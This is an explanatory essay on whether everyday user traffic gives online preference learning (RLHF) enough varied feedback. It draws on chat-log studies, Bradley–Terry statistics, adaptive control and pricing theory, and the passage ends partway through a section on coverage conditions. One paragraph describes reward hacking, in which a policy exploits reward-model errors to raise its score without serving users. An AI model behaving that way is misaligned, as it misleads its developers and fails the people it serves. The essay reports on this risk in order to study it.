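# Does everyday user traffic give online preference learning enough variation?

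## How an assistant learns from its users' choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Researchers call each recorded pick a comparison. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score how good a response is, and training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. The language model is called the policy because it amounts to a rule for producing a response to any prompt.

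The simplest version of RLHF runs once on a fixed dataset, but production systems rarely work that way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. In online preference learning, the current policy writes the responses that get the next feedback. A released assistant is an obvious place to do this, because users bring their own prompts and some of them react to the answers. Their prompts and conversations are the deployment traffic.

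This feedback is cheap and plentiful, and it concerns things people actually want. But people may mostly want the same few things. Feedback would then pile up on, say, emails and homework, and thin out on the user who has taken too many pills, where a bad answer costs far more. That worry contains three separate questions:

- Is deployment traffic repetitive?
- Does repetition leave the reward underdetermined, so that several versions of it fit the data equally well but disagree elsewhere?
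- Does the disagreement do harm in situations where the stakes are high?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Users could keep raising the same topics while the responses still differed in every way that matters to the reward. A policy can also behave well in a situation that its reward model misjudges, because of what it learned in earlier training.

### One round of the loop

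*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) divides each round into three steps: collecting a comparison, refitting the reward model and updating the policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Google DeepMind in enough detail to follow.

The online algorithm starts with a batch of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the policy, a Gemma model with about nine billion parameters, writes sixteen responses, choosing words with enough randomness that the responses can differ. The algorithm picks two of the sixteen at random, collects a choice between them, and uses the 64 choices to adjust the reward model. It then updates the policy using two pairs per prompt: the randomly picked pair and the pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The update makes a response more probable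 to the extent that the reward model gives it a better than even chance of beating its partner, while a penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent versions. The algorithm then repeats the policy update on a fresh batch of 64 prompts, selecting pairs by the reward model's scores alone. This second update uses the reward model in place of people's choices on the new responses, so the model's errors pass directly into the policy.

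An offline version of the same procedure gathers every comparison on responses from the starting policy before it fits anything. The online version keeps changing which responses are compared, but it does not change the prompts. In this study, the prompts were 200,000 unique ones from an internal repository, and a simulator made the comparisons in place of people. The simulator was a larger reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback. The study describes the procedure well, but it provides no evidence about how real traffic affects it.

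Feedback in live products is messier, partly because most of it is a reaction to one response, not a choice between two. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's AI assistant, which about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive. The hearts cluster in a few kinds of conversation (emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations, personal writing), and users often send them as a friendly way to end the chat. Meta trained a model to predict which responses would get a heart and used its score as one of three rewards for updating the policy. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Tahaei (2026) found that current feedback tools use unclear terms and are hard to discover, which may partly explain why so few users react.

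Other companies learn from their users in different ways. In an April 2025 model update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns users' interactions with the current version of its model into reward signals and produces a new version every five hours. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that for Meta's social chatbots, trained annotators supply the main preference signal and user reactions play a supporting part. Many of the conversations these annotators judge still come from live traffic, so hiring annotators does not by itself change which situations are judged.

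### What one comparison reveals

To get from choices to a score, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, a) for the reward of response a to prompt x. The chance that a person prefers a to another response a′ is then

P(a preferred to a′) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt therefore changes no predicted choice, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. This ambiguity is harmless because a policy only has to rank the responses to a given prompt, and the constant does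 not affect their ranking. Ambiguity is harmful when it concerns the differences between those responses' rewards.

Theorists usually go on to assume that the reward is linear, r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a). Here φ is a list of features describing the prompt and response together, and θ holds a weight for each feature. In practice the features can come from the last layer of a language model; Li and colleagues used 4,096 of them. The difference in reward between two responses is then θ·z, with

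z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′).

A comparison provides information about a linear reward only through this difference vector z and the user's choice. If the two responses have the same value for a feature, that feature cancels out, and the comparison provides no information about its weight. Fitting the reward then becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the difference vectors, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey of the statistics, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

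The regression also comes with a measure of its own precision. If p is the chance that a person picks the first response, the comparison contributes p(1−p)zzᵀ to the information matrix H:

H = Σ p(1−p) zzᵀ, summed over all comparisons.

The term zzᵀ gives the direction of the reward that the comparison measures, and the factor p(1−p) measures how uncertain the choice was. The factor peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and drops to about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so it takes about 25 choices at p = 0.99 to match one at p = 0.5. The factor is even smaller for hearts. If a typical message has a 0.1% chance of getting one, it is about 0.001. With enough data, the inverse of H approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, and the square roots of its diagonal entries are their standard errors.

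Take a reward with just two features. Feature 1 is whether a response is brief, and feature 2 is whether it tells the user to get urgent medical help. Out of 10,000 comparisons, 9,990 pair responses that differ only in brevity, so z = (1, 0), and 10 pair responses that differ only in the medical advice, so z = (0, 1). Let p be 0.5 throughout. That means people have no leaning either way, which is artificial, but it is the case in which every comparison is worth the most. H is then diagonal:

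| Feature | Comparisons | Entry in H | Standard error of the weight | Choice probabilities compatible with the data (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: brevity | 9,990 | 2,497.5 | 0.02 | 49% to 51% |
| 2: urgent medical advice | 10 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 22% to 78% |

The data are enough to estimate the preference for brevity precisely, but they are consistent with people wanting medical advice anywhere from one time in four to three times in four. The normal approximation is rough with ten comparisons, but the exact binomial interval for five picks out of ten is even wider, at 19% to 81%. The error also affects predictions for any new pair of responses that differs on the poorly measured feature. For a difference vector z, the standard error of the predicted reward difference is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which is again 0.63 for z = (1, 1), even though the weight on brevity is known almost exactly.

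More traffic of the same kind helps, but slowly. To measure the second weight as precisely as the first, a developer would need another 9,980 comparisons on medical advice. If they couldn't request these directly and had to wait for users to supply them at a rate of one in a thousand, they would need about ten million comparisons in all. This gap is the reason for active querying, in which an algorithm chooses the comparisons to have labelled. If there were no comparisons on medical advice instead of ten, the second entry of H would be zero and every weight on feature 2 would fit equally well. Proofs of underdetermination formalize this situation.

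The example simplifies in one important way by giving the rare situation a feature of its own. Real features overlap. If the weight on "answers the question correctly" is the same for recipes as for overdoses, then a million comparisons about recipes also provide some information about overdoses. Real reward models also adjust their features during training, so H is only a local approximation for them. The mathematics takes as given how much a rare situation shares with common ones, and much of the disagreement over whether everyday traffic suffices is about how much they share.

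### Missing prompts and missing variety in the responses

The second entry of H could be small because prompts about overdoses rarely arrive, or because they arrive often but the policy answers every one in the same way, so the two responses never differ on feature 2. In both cases the data lack informative variation, meaning differences that can be used to distinguish one possible reward from another.

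Asghari and colleagues give an example of responses that are too alike. The prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative in sentiment. Two of the sixteen sampled responses are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a choice between them provides almost no information about which answer the user prefers. A choice between two others, "positive" and "Neutral.", does show this because the answers differ.

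The shortage can also be systematic. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, users' choices will not reveal who wants it. To measure how often this happens, the researchers sampled sets of four responses in the usual way from 21 language models, using 60 everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets contained at least one response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards "survival" values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). Increasing the randomness of the sampling did not reliably raise these figures. Asking a single model to write four responses representing diverse values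 raised them to 60% and 53%.

So sampling other responses can fix at least much of this shortage, and the prompt that exposed it can be tried again. In a live product, though, a user has to read the unusual response. Li and colleagues account for this in their measure of regret, which is the reward lost compared with always giving the best response. In deployment, they count both responses the user sees, so the algorithm can't include a bad one just to learn from it without adding to its regret.

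Varying the responses can't produce comparisons on prompts that users never send. If a user asks for a dinner recipe, the comparisons will be about dinner, however many ways the policy answers. Li and colleagues distinguish active data collection, where the algorithm picks the prompt and both responses, from deployment, where users supply the prompts and the algorithm picks only the responses. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly assume that each round draws its prompts from a fixed distribution, and they explore only through the choice of the two policies that answer them. Asghari and colleagues leave the selection of prompts to future work. A developer who wants comparisons on situations missing from that day's traffic has to get the prompts elsewhere, as Meta did when it trained a separate safety reward model on a curated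 set of adversarial prompts.

A product with enough traffic may still collect feedback on rare situations. If one message in a thousand concerns some rare situation, and users react to one message in a thousand whatever its subject, then one message in a million yields feedback on that situation. A product handling hundreds of millions of messages a day would collect hundreds of such reactions daily. But it is doubtful that users react equally often to every subject, given how Meta's hearts cluster. Prompts that draw no reaction are missing from the feedback, as are prompts that nobody sends, although the developer can find the unrated prompts in the logs and pass them to annotators.

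### How a high average hides a rare mistake

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. Suppose people pick the better response 90% of the time in both common and rare situations, and rare situations account for one comparison in a thousand. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly will agree with 90% of the choices. One that ranks the common pairs correctly but gets every rare pair backwards will agree with 89.92%. On a test set of 1,000 comparisons, chance alone moves the result by about one percentage point either way, and on average only one comparison would come from a rare situation.

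The training objective has the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, judge a policy by its average or total reward over the prompts that arrive. Xiong and colleagues also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, a situation that makes up a thousandth of the traffic can add at most 0.001 to the average reward lost, however badly the policy handles it. If one such failure does ten thousand times as much damage as a clumsy email, the scale cannot represent that damage, and a policy can fail every time the situation arises and still meet a guarantee of low average regret.

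Liu and colleagues note that a policy trained against a reward model drifts towards the responses with the highest scores, including those that score high by mistake. The reward model's accuracy on the old policy's responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on these new ones. Reward hacking occurs when the policy exploits such mistakes, raising its score without giving people what they want. Online preference learning partly corrects this, because people see the new responses in the next round and can reject them. But the correction is limited to prompts on which somebody gives feedback. On all other prompts, the reward model's mistakes can persist from one round to the next while the policy continues to change.

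## What logs of real conversations show about repetition

Commercial developers rarely release their users' conversations, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, so most of the public evidence on repetition comes from two collections that researchers built by giving people free access to chatbots. Zheng and colleagues gathered the first, LMSYS-Chat-1M, between April and August 2023. It contains a million conversations with 25 models. Their website required no registration and hosted Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for one. The second collection, WildChat, contains conversations with OpenAI's GPT models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Users got free access if they let researchers publish their chats. WildChat's first release has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and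 a second release, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025.

### How much the filters remove

Researchers usually clean these logs before using them, and most estimates of repetition come from that cleaning. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) were training a model to imitate users and wanted to exclude formulaic messages that people had pasted in. They dropped every conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence found more than 100 times in the collection. After they had removed exact copies and everything that also appears in the first WildChat release, this filter cut the English conversations in WildChat-4.8M from 1,016,665 to 247,830. It cut the first release from 474,405 conversations to 301,396.

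The filter removed 76% of the newer data and 36% of the older, but users did not necessarily become twice as repetitive. The threshold is a fixed count of 100, so a phrase used at the same rate is more likely to pass it in a larger dataset. The filter also discards every matching conversation, including the first, and it can catch ordinary phrasing, since "I want you to act as a" is already seven words long.

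Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) were more selective in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They also counted seven-word sequences in the first WildChat release, but then read the most frequent ones to find templates, which are fixed texts in which users change only a small part. Removing near-duplicates reduced the number of English conversations from 478,498 to 384,336. One template appeared in 81,196 conversations, about a sixth of the English total, so it may account for most of the reduction.

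Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025), in *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, compared whole conversations in all languages using MinHash. MinHash condenses each text into a short signature, and texts that share much of their wording tend to get matching signatures. After they removed near-duplicates, about 520,000 of roughly 990,000 conversations remained.

*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) tried to remove prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M that a program had probably sent. One such prompt, "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt", occurs almost a thousand times. The paper removed opening messages that occurred more than three times and conversations whose opening messages shared their first or last 25 characters, which left about 295,000 of 777,000 English conversations. The second rule is broad, since many unrelated questions begin with "What is the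 difference between", which is 30 characters long.

| Collection | What the filter removes | Before | After | Removed | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release, English | Near-duplicates, found by inspecting frequent sequences | 478,498 | 384,336 | 20% | Naous and colleagues |
| WildChat, first release, English | Openings with a frequent seven-word sequence | 474,405 | 301,396 | 36% | Suh and colleagues |
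| WildChat, first release, all languages | Conversations with similar text throughout | about 990,000 | about 520,000 | 47% | Zhang, Kim and Deng |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | Repeated openings, or openings that start or end alike | 777,000 | 295,000 | 62% | Schneider and colleagues |
| WildChat-4.8M, English, new conversations only | Openings with a frequent seven-word sequence | 1,016,665 | 247,830 | 76% | Suh and colleagues |

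Estimates of the duplication rate in the first WildChat release alone range from 20% to 47%, depending mostly on the choice of filter.

Later traffic on Chatbot Arena repeats less than most of these figures suggest. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, an average of 20% of prompts were exact or near duplicates of others from the same month, with a peak of 26.5% in March 2025. (Near duplicates here are prompts whose numerical representations have a cosine similarity above 0.95.) The overlap between months is smaller. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% including near duplicates. The mix of users also changes, with Russian prompts rising from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

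### Templates are not the same as repeated information

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) examined what the templates in WildChat-4.8M were for. They counted a conversation as templated if its first 500 characters also opened at least 99 others, and 39% of the collection was templated by that definition. The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, sets up a playful companion for group chats in the game Blockman Go. Others are for checking whether a text is a job description, labeling terms in financial documents, or tidying up lists of ingredients. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in bursts after September 2024. This pattern looks more like software repeatedly calling a free model than people chatting.

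If a developer drew prompts at random and paid annotators to compare responses, much of the budget would go to scripted prompts. But scripts don't click feedback buttons, so they should barely affect the reactions that users volunteer. Large consumer products may also attract fewer scripts than a free demo does, although we can't tell from the public logs.

Messages that people write themselves seem to repeat much less. After removing the templates, Naous and colleagues divided WildChat so that no user appeared in both the training and the test set. Only 4.19% of the seven-word sequences in the opening messages overlapped between the two sets. This figure measures wording, though, and different people can easily ask for the same thing in different words.

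The wording of prompts can overstate or understate how much new information they provide for learning the reward. The second most common template, which opens 145,547 conversations, is a request for Midjourney image-generator prompts based on a concept the user supplies, and that concept can be different every time. Even an exact repeat of a prompt can provide new information if the policy writes a different pair of responses.

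Conversely, ten thousand people can each word a request for a polite email differently and get pairs of responses that differ only in tone and length. None of the filters would remove these prompts unless they shared phrases, but the comparisons would add little beyond a more precise estimate of the reward's weights on tone and length. The duplication rate therefore does not establish whether the reward is underdetermined.

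### What people ask for, and who asks

Repetition of topics is closer than repetition of wording to the kind that matters, but the public logs are unusual in their topics too. Zhang, Kim and Deng kept only WildChat users with at least ten sessions, so their figures describe regular users. Of these users' conversations, 39% involved creative writing, 26% entertainment and 17% software, with up to three topics allowed per conversation. One subtopic, fan fiction and crossovers, covered 25,629 of the 182,330 conversations.

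Zheng and colleagues sorted 100,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M into 20 clusters and found that most of the questions were about coding and software. Two of the clusters contained many prompts from a single template, and they warned that the distribution might not match real-world use. After Schneider and colleagues removed the prompts that appeared automated, only 53,000 of the remaining 295,000 conversations were about coding, while 132,000 were questions about general knowledge. The two studies defined their categories differently, so automated prompts may not explain the whole difference. Chatbot Arena's coverage is also uneven, with a released sample of 33,000 conversations containing dozens of questions about Star Trek but none that mention Chaucer.

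Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with a mainstream product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They used Copilot conversations from April to September 2024, after Microsoft had removed likely bots, and had a language model assign each conversation to one of 30 subject areas. The table gives shares for people who used each service on at most ten days, and includes only WildChat data from before scripts dominated its traffic.

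| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Business and finance | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |

Copilot's traffic is spread more evenly across subjects than WildChat's. Its three largest subjects account for 25% of conversations, compared with 43% in WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use and that its users most resemble Copilot's most active users.

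Conversations can cover many subjects but few kinds of task. At the start of the period, 62% of the tasks people brought to Copilot were simple factual lookups, and six months later the share was still 49%. A question about a film and one about a tax deadline differ in subject, but the user mostly wants a short, correct answer to each. If the reward depends on features these questions share, many lookups will provide information about the same few weights.

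Use is also uneven across people. The number of days people used Copilot follows a heavy-tailed distribution, with many occasional users and a few very frequent ones. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied 7,955 WildChat users with more than three sessions each. A core group of 2,032 people, who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days, accounted for 42% of the sessions. That is a moderate concentration, but the study left out people who came only a few times. It also identified users by IP address, which can merge several people into one or split one person into several.

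On Copilot, frequent users also do more programming and creative writing than occasional users and ask less about travel, home repairs and shopping. If everyone gave feedback on the same share of their messages, each frequent user would supply more feedback than an occasional user, so frequent users' tasks would make up a larger share of the feedback than if each user counted equally.

### Whether habits narrow with use

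If people settled into a few uses over time, long-running feedback from the same users would become less varied. To test whether people do this, Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users, chosen to include people at every level of activity. They divided each person's active days into quarters and counted the different tasks and subjects in each quarter. The counts fell by about 10% to 30% between the first quarter and the last. They would also fall if people held fewer conversations later, so the narrowing may be smaller than it looks. In WildChat, occasional and moderately active users broadened their use, while the most active showed no significant change.

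Zhu and colleagues used a version of WildChat that separates what a user requests from the wording around the request, such as "could you please help me". Both became more uniform with experience, but people settled on their phrasing within a handful of sessions and then used it for a much more diverse set of tasks. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they experimented more with their phrasing again. A product that updates its model often might therefore regain some variety, although new phrasing doesn't necessarily bring new situations.

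A reward model usually learns from all users' feedback together, so narrowing by individual users matters less if new users keep arriving with different needs. On Copilot, text generation grew from 6% to 12% of tasks over the six months, and information gathering grew from 13% to 19%, even though individual users changed little. Hicke and Tomlinson traced these shifts to new users whose habits differed from those of earlier ones. Narrowing would be a greater concern for a model that learns separately for each person, or for a product whose user base has stopped growing.

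### How often the stakes are high

Broad topic categories make dangerous situations look more common than they are. Health and medicine make up 6.5% of conversations among Copilot's occasional users, but most health questions are probably routine. In Zhang, Kim and Deng's WildChat sample of 182,330 conversations, 4,669 (2.6%) concerned medicine and health, and only 378, about one in 480, concerned pharmacology and medication safety. Some of those were presumably ordinary questions about side effects, so cases like the earlier example of a user who has taken too many pills would be rarer still.

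An automated moderation tool from OpenAI flagged 863 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, or 0.09%, for self-harm. The true rate of people at risk could be higher or lower. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations that the tool had missed. But the tool classifies only the text, not the user's circumstances, so it can also flag fiction and attempts to provoke the model. Both are common on a site that people visit to test chatbots. When Schneider and colleagues read toxic conversations from the same collection, they found that users had mostly asked for the toxic content or provoked it.

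The standard release of WildChat-4.8M leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the total. For the first WildChat release, its creators identified such conversations partly with OpenAI's moderation tool, which covers self-harm, so the standard release may lack some conversations about self-harm.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because these rates are so low, a small change in how OpenAI detects such conversations can change the estimates considerably.

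### How many of these conversations get feedback

Naous and colleagues point out that people typically stop replying without giving explicit feedback, which fits the 0.1% rate of hearts in Meta's assistant.

Developers can also look for reactions in what users write next, but many conversations end before users have much chance to react. In LMSYS-Chat-1M the average conversation has two turns, and in WildChat 91% have five or fewer. Schneider and colleagues found that users who say thank you usually do so in their last message, and that thanks become more frequent up to the fourth turn. Counting thanks therefore overrepresents users who stayed and misses those who left after a bad first answer.

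Chatbot Arena gets more feedback because voting is the purpose of the site, but most of the votes are on opening answers. In an early release of 33,000 conversations with votes, the average conversation lasted 1.2 turns. Such votes would be little help in detecting a risk that emerges after a long exchange.

Rare situations receive few ratings when users rate only a small share of conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that a product logs 10 million conversations, that 0.05% of them involve a particular high-stakes situation, and that users rate 1% of conversations regardless of subject. Users would then rate 50 of the 5,000 relevant conversations, out of 100,000 ratings in total. If they rated 0.1% of conversations, which is closer to the rate for Meta's hearts, they would rate five of the relevant ones.

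Fifty ratings still give some information. If they were all comparisons that measured a single feature, with evenly split choices as in the earlier example, the 95% range for the choice probability would be about 36% to 64%. But a high-stakes situation rarely involves only one feature. Someone who mentions suicide may be in immediate danger, worried about a friend or writing a novel, and the best response is different in each case. If the 50 comparisons were divided equally among ten separate features, each would get five, and the range for each would widen to about 15% to 85%.

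The largest products, however, are unlikely to lack labels in absolute terms for situations as common as this one. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so OpenAI's 0.15% corresponds to roughly 1.2 million people a week. If each sent just one relevant message and one message in a thousand drew a reaction, there would be about 1,200 reactions a week, or more than 60,000 a year. But a person in crisis may not give the highest rating to the safest answer. A shortage is more plausible for smaller products, for situations thousands of times rarer, and for subjects on which users seldom react.

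But more traffic does not raise the share of ratings that concern such situations, so a reward model's mistakes on them still barely affect its average error.

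## When repeated situations leave the reward undetermined

Control engineers worked out how repetitive data affect a learner decades before language models were trained on user feedback. An adaptive controller steers a machine whose properties are not known in advance, adjusting its own parameters until the machine's output follows a desired output. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control* (Boyd and Sastry, 1986) analyses a standard controller of this kind. The gap between the two outputs shrinks to zero, but the parameters may settle on the wrong values or never settle.

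This happens because the controller changes its parameters only in response to an error in the output. Suppose the output is θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂, with true weights of 3 and 1, and both inputs always equal 1. The output is then always 4, and a controller with weights of 2 and 2, or 10 and −6, will predict it perfectly. The error appears only when the inputs change. If they become 1 and −1, the true output is 2, but these controllers predict 0 and 16.

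Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. Write wₜ for the vector of input signals at time t. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length N and a positive number ε such that, over every window of N steps,

Σ wₜwₜᵀ ≽ εI,

where I is the identity matrix. In other words, for every direction v of length 1, the sum of (v·wₜ)² over the window is at least ε, so the signals must vary in every direction. In the example, wₜ is always (1, 1), and the sum is zero in the direction of (1, −1).

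The sum is the information matrix H without the weights p(1−p). But H adds up all the data, whereas persistent excitation requires enough variation in each window. *Parameter Convergence and Uniqueness in Nonminimal Parameterizations for Multivariable Adaptive Control*, by Willner, Heymann and Bodson, explains that without persistent excitation, noise makes the parameters drift, and the system can show sudden bursts of bad behaviour. Even without noise, a controller that has tracked a constant signal well for a long time may respond wildly when the signal changes. A reward model that learns from each new batch of comparisons and then discards it could drift similarly. Refitting on all past comparisons would protect against this.

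Boyd and Sastry also found that the reference signal, which sets the controller's target output, has enough variety when it contains at least as many frequencies as there are unknown parameters. With n parameters and only k frequencies, the parameters approach a set of dimension n − k, whose members all behave identically at those k frequencies. Similarly, a linear reward with 4,096 features needs 4,096 linearly independent difference vectors.

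Real traffic would probably pass that test easily. Boyd and Sastry stress that only very special signals, such as a constant or a single sine wave, fail their test, and no assistant's traffic is that monotonous. The size of ε matters more, because if some direction varies only slightly, the learner can in principle get it right but may take a very long time.

### A seller who stops learning

A learner's own choices can also stop it from getting new information. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who quotes a price to each customer and knows that one of two demand models is true. Under the first, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p, and the best price is about 0.78. Under the second, the chance is 0.8 − 0.3p, and the best price is about 1.33. After each customer, the seller updates their belief about which model is true and then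 quotes the price that currently looks most profitable.

At a price of 1, both models predict a 50% chance of a sale, so the customer's decision provides no evidence about which model is true. A seller who gives the second model a probability of two thirds will think 1 is the best price. They will then have no reason to change it, and they can't learn from sales at that price that they should.

Sellers who start with other beliefs can end up there too. Harrison and colleagues prove that the belief can approach two thirds but never cross it. If the seller starts at 50–50 and the second model is true, the belief always converges to two thirds. If the first model is true, their formula gives a 50% chance of the same outcome. A seller stuck at a price of 1 permanently loses 6% to 8% of the attainable revenue per customer. In simulations, the average loss after 500 customers equaled the ideal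 revenue from about 27 customers.

A little experimentation fixes this. When the seller instead quoted a test price of 0.5 whenever their belief came close to two thirds, the loss over 2,000 customers was only about four customers' worth. Some sellers don't need to experiment. With a certain pair of S-shaped demand curves, the price that looks best jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes. This skips the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller quickly learns which model is true.

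The problem can also arise with more than two candidate models. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, let both coefficients of a straight-line demand curve be unknown. They prove that if a seller always charges the price that looks best, there is a positive probability that the price never converges to the best one. Their proof covers only the case where the seller gets stuck at the highest allowed price, which may be very unlikely, but their simulations suggest that the price practically never converges to the best one. Keskin and Zeevi (2018), in *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control*, prove a similar result for a single unknown parameter. They also show that the learner may escape this problem if the true parameter keeps drifting at the right rate, or if the learner limits how much old data it uses.

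In preference learning, the equivalent is a policy that settles on one style of answer, so that choices between its responses provide little information about any other style. The analogy is closest for a single common prompt, because an assistant's users keep bringing new prompts, whereas the seller controls everything that varies.

Wrong parameters don't always matter. Den Boer and Zwart compare the seller with an operator who must hold a machine's output at a fixed target. If the operator's model predicts the target and the machine delivers it, the operator has succeeded, even if the model is wrong about everything else. A seller whose sales match the forecast at the current price still doesn't know whether another price would earn more. An assistant is in the seller's position, because users who are content with its current answers provide no evidence about answers it never gives.

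### One unusual prompt among ten thousand

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound that applies directly to comparisons. The learner draws T prompts at random from a pool of N, collects one comparison on each, and fits a linear reward by maximum likelihood. It then always gives the response that this reward scores highest.

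In their construction, every prompt has just two possible responses, and the first is always better. On all but one of the prompts, the difference vector is z_g = (1, 0). On the one unusual prompt, it is z_b = (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are θ* = α(1/2, √3/2), where α sets the scale. The better response therefore leads by the same amount everywhere:

- z_g·θ* = α/2
- z_b·θ* = −α/4 + 3α/4 = α/2

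To continue the earlier example, let feature 1 be brevity and feature 2 be urgent medical advice. On ordinary prompts, the better response is the briefer one. On the unusual prompt, the better response is longer but tells the user to get help.

The proof then has four steps:

1. The learner draws only ordinary prompts with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
2. Das and colleagues set α = 2 ln(N − 1), so people choose the better response with probability 1 − 1/N. Given step 1, all T choices favour the better response with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
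3. If both things happen, the data support as large a weight on feature 1 as possible and reveal nothing about feature 2. The learner may only consider weight vectors of length α or less, so its estimate is (α, 0).
4. On the unusual prompt, the estimated lead is z_b·(α, 0) = −α/2. The learner picks the worse response and loses α/2.

The probability of both events is (1 − 1/N)^(2T), which is at least 1 − 2T/N. With N = 10,000 prompts and T = 100 labels, the learner misranks the unusual prompt with probability at least 0.98. It loses about 9.2 units of reward on that prompt, but the average loss over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001.

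The learner's estimated weights fit the data barely better than the true weights do. They give the 100 observed choices a probability of almost exactly 100%, compared with 99% under the true weights. That difference is enough for the learner to choose weights that reverse the ranking on the unusual prompt.

How much this result should worry a developer depends on what the unusual prompt is. The result concerns the worst prompt, since Das and colleagues define the learner's loss as its loss on that prompt. This is the right measure if the unusual prompt comes from someone who has taken an overdose, but not if it is a harmless oddity.

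The result also holds only when there are far fewer labels than prompts. As Das and colleagues note, a learner with more labels than prompts could label every prompt. Even with random draws, the unusual prompt has a 63% chance of appearing within 10,000 labels and a 99% chance within about 46,000. In this construction, a single comparison on it would typically correct the ranking. Large products collect far more reactions than that, so the theorem is relevant to them mainly for much rarer prompts.

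The choices are also unrealistically consistent, with people picking the better response 99.99% of the time. If the figure were 90%, the true lead would be about 2.2 and α about 4.4. If 90 of 100 choices on ordinary prompts then favoured the better response, every weight vector with a first entry of 2.2 would fit equally well, with the second entry anywhere from −3.8 to 3.8. The estimated lead on the unusual prompt could range from −4.4 to 2.2. The data no longer favour the wrong ranking, but they don't rule it out. Learners often break such ties by keeping the weights small, which here sets the second weight to zero and gives the wrong ranking again. Noisier choices therefore reduce the loss from 9.2 to 2.2 but don't eliminate it.

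I most doubt the assumption that, on the unusual prompt, the better response is worse on the one feature that the ordinary prompts reward. If z_b were (1/2, √3/2) instead, the same estimate would rank the responses to the unusual prompt correctly, even with no data on that prompt. Ordinary traffic can therefore help with a rare situation or mislead about it, depending on whether the features it rewards also favor the better response there. The theorem shows that a misleading case exists, but not how common such cases are.

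Each prompt has only two responses, so choosing responses differently could not help this learner. Das and colleagues instead propose choosing which prompts to label.

### What coverage conditions leave out

Theorists usually express what the data must contain as a coverage condition. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) compares two such conditions. Here, π(y|x) is the probability that a policy π gives response y to prompt x, and π₀ is the starting policy, which generates the responses that people compare.

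Global coverage means that some constant C satisfies

π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≤ C

for every policy π, every response y and every prompt x that can arrive. Since some policy always gives y, the starting policy must give every possible response with probability at least 1/C. Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies that stay within a set distance of the starting policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

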